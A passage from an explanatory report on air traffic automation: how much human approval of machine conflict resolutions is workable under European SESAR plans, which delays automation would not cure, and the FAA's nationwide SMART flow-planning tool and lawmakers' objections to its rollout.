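The 1,450 conflicts in NASA's traffic come to roughly 15 per sector per hour, or one every four minutes. If a controller needed a minute to judge each solution, approvals would take about a quarter of the controller's time, even at twice the normal traffic. The share would be higher at peaks, and new routes would create further conflicts, but the number of approvals alone does not rule out requiring human consent.

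With 62 aircraft on the screen, a controller could still press the button to approve a solution but would often not know the traffic well enough to refuse a bad one. Requiring consent would then add delay without adding much control. Nobody could take over that much traffic if the machine failed. A large enough increase in capacity within one sector therefore requires less human control in practice, whatever the official level of automation. Smaller increases may not, and providers can also gain capacity by moving sector boundaries or opening more sectors, if they have the staff.

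Saving fuel could require many more instructions than resolving conflicts does. In a sector with 75 flights an hour, improving each flight's path twice would require 150 approvals an hour, or one every 24 seconds, and human consent would be a bottleneck. But a provider could let the machine grant short cuts that create no conflict, and still require human approval for instructions that resolve conflicts. It could also improve many paths before departure, when people have plenty of time to check them.

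Delegating more flights to the machine does not necessarily free the controller either, as the Delft experiment with six Maastricht controllers showed. A capacity estimate that assumed a fixed saving per delegated flight would have been wrong in that experiment.

### Delays that automated separation would not cure

Some of today's delay has little to do with how fast controllers can resolve conflicts. The SESAR Joint Undertaking calls bad weather an increasingly important constraint on en-route capacity, and the war in Ukraine has closed part of the airspace. Software may find better routes around a storm or closed airspace, but aircraft still have less airspace to use.

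Staffing also matters. Maastricht credited its low delays in 2025 partly to stable staffing. One centre's experience may not hold across Europe, but it shows that delays can be kept low without changing who makes the decisions. Providers that are short of controllers can train more people sooner than they can introduce level 4 automation, which is due in 2045. This weakens the argument that automation is their best remedy.

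Europe also divides the work among many organisations. The wider European region, including countries outside the EU, has 67 en-route control centres. The SESAR Joint Undertaking estimates that each centre renews its main system about every 20 years, at an average cost of EUR 110 million. Common systems and better cross-border coordination could save money and remove bottlenecks while controllers keep full authority. Most of the automation also depends on them, because a machine that plans 15 minutes ahead needs information about what the next centre will do.

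Airport capacity also limits the gains. The Joint Undertaking expects SESAR to raise it by only 16–20% by 2050, while the number of flights grows by 57%. Many airports have spare runway time, but the fullest ones could not accept all the extra flights that automated sectors might handle. The benefit calculation assumes that airports and airspace will expand together.

The slow adoption of existing tools is probably the strongest argument against waiting for level 4. Most of the capacity benefits come from Common Project 1 and the tools due by 2035, so delays to these would deprive Europe of gains that require no change in the controller's authority.

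### SMART, a planning tool in use in the United States

The United States is trying to reduce delays by planning flights better, without changing how aircraft are kept apart. On 21 September 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) for flights at three airports around Washington. The FAA says that it and the airlines often plan with different data and timetables, so some problems appear only when flights are at the gate or already in the air. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford argues in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that, with better predictions, relatively small changes to schedules and routes can prevent congestion.

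SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity. Specialists in Washington review the results and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, according to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026). The centre passes them to the affected facilities, where local managers decide whether to follow them. Controllers remain responsible for separation. On SESAR's scale, SMART would be at about level 1, applied to traffic flows rather than individual conflicts.

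On 10 November, the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres. It credited the tool with helping to find new routes for 180 flights since September, or fewer than four a day. On average, these flights took 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons (about 240 kilograms) less fuel. By comparison, SESAR hopes to save 600 kilograms on the average flight by 2050. The FAA's early results come from a small area and are too few to show what the tool can do for a whole country. The savings also depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the new route, and a reroute that helps one flight may add work or delay in another sector.

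The main criticism is the lack of safety evidence. In a letter of 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Several sources had told them that frontline staff heard about the tool only days before its introduction, or not at all. The lawmakers feared that it would add to the workload of already overworked controllers. They also objected to a first trial in the Washington area, where a collision between an airliner and a military helicopter had killed 67 people in January 2025.

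Ryan reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026) that the lawmakers had asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation. The FAA expanded the system after 50 days and had not answered their questions about testing and training. Eight weeks earlier, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had promised that AI would be "a slow roll into the airspace".

A second letter, from 24 House Democrats, followed on 24 November. According to Ryan's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (2026), they asked which data the FAA used to validate SMART and what would protect operations if it failed. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout, and mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA attributes the stop to a telecommunications failure and rules out SMART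 as a cause because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

That separation limits the harm SMART can do but does not remove the need for evidence. A wrong forecast could lead managers to send too many flights into one sector, and the controllers there would have to handle them. To show a benefit, the FAA would have to compare rerouted flights with similar flights on similar days, and include the effects on delays to other flights and on controllers' workload.
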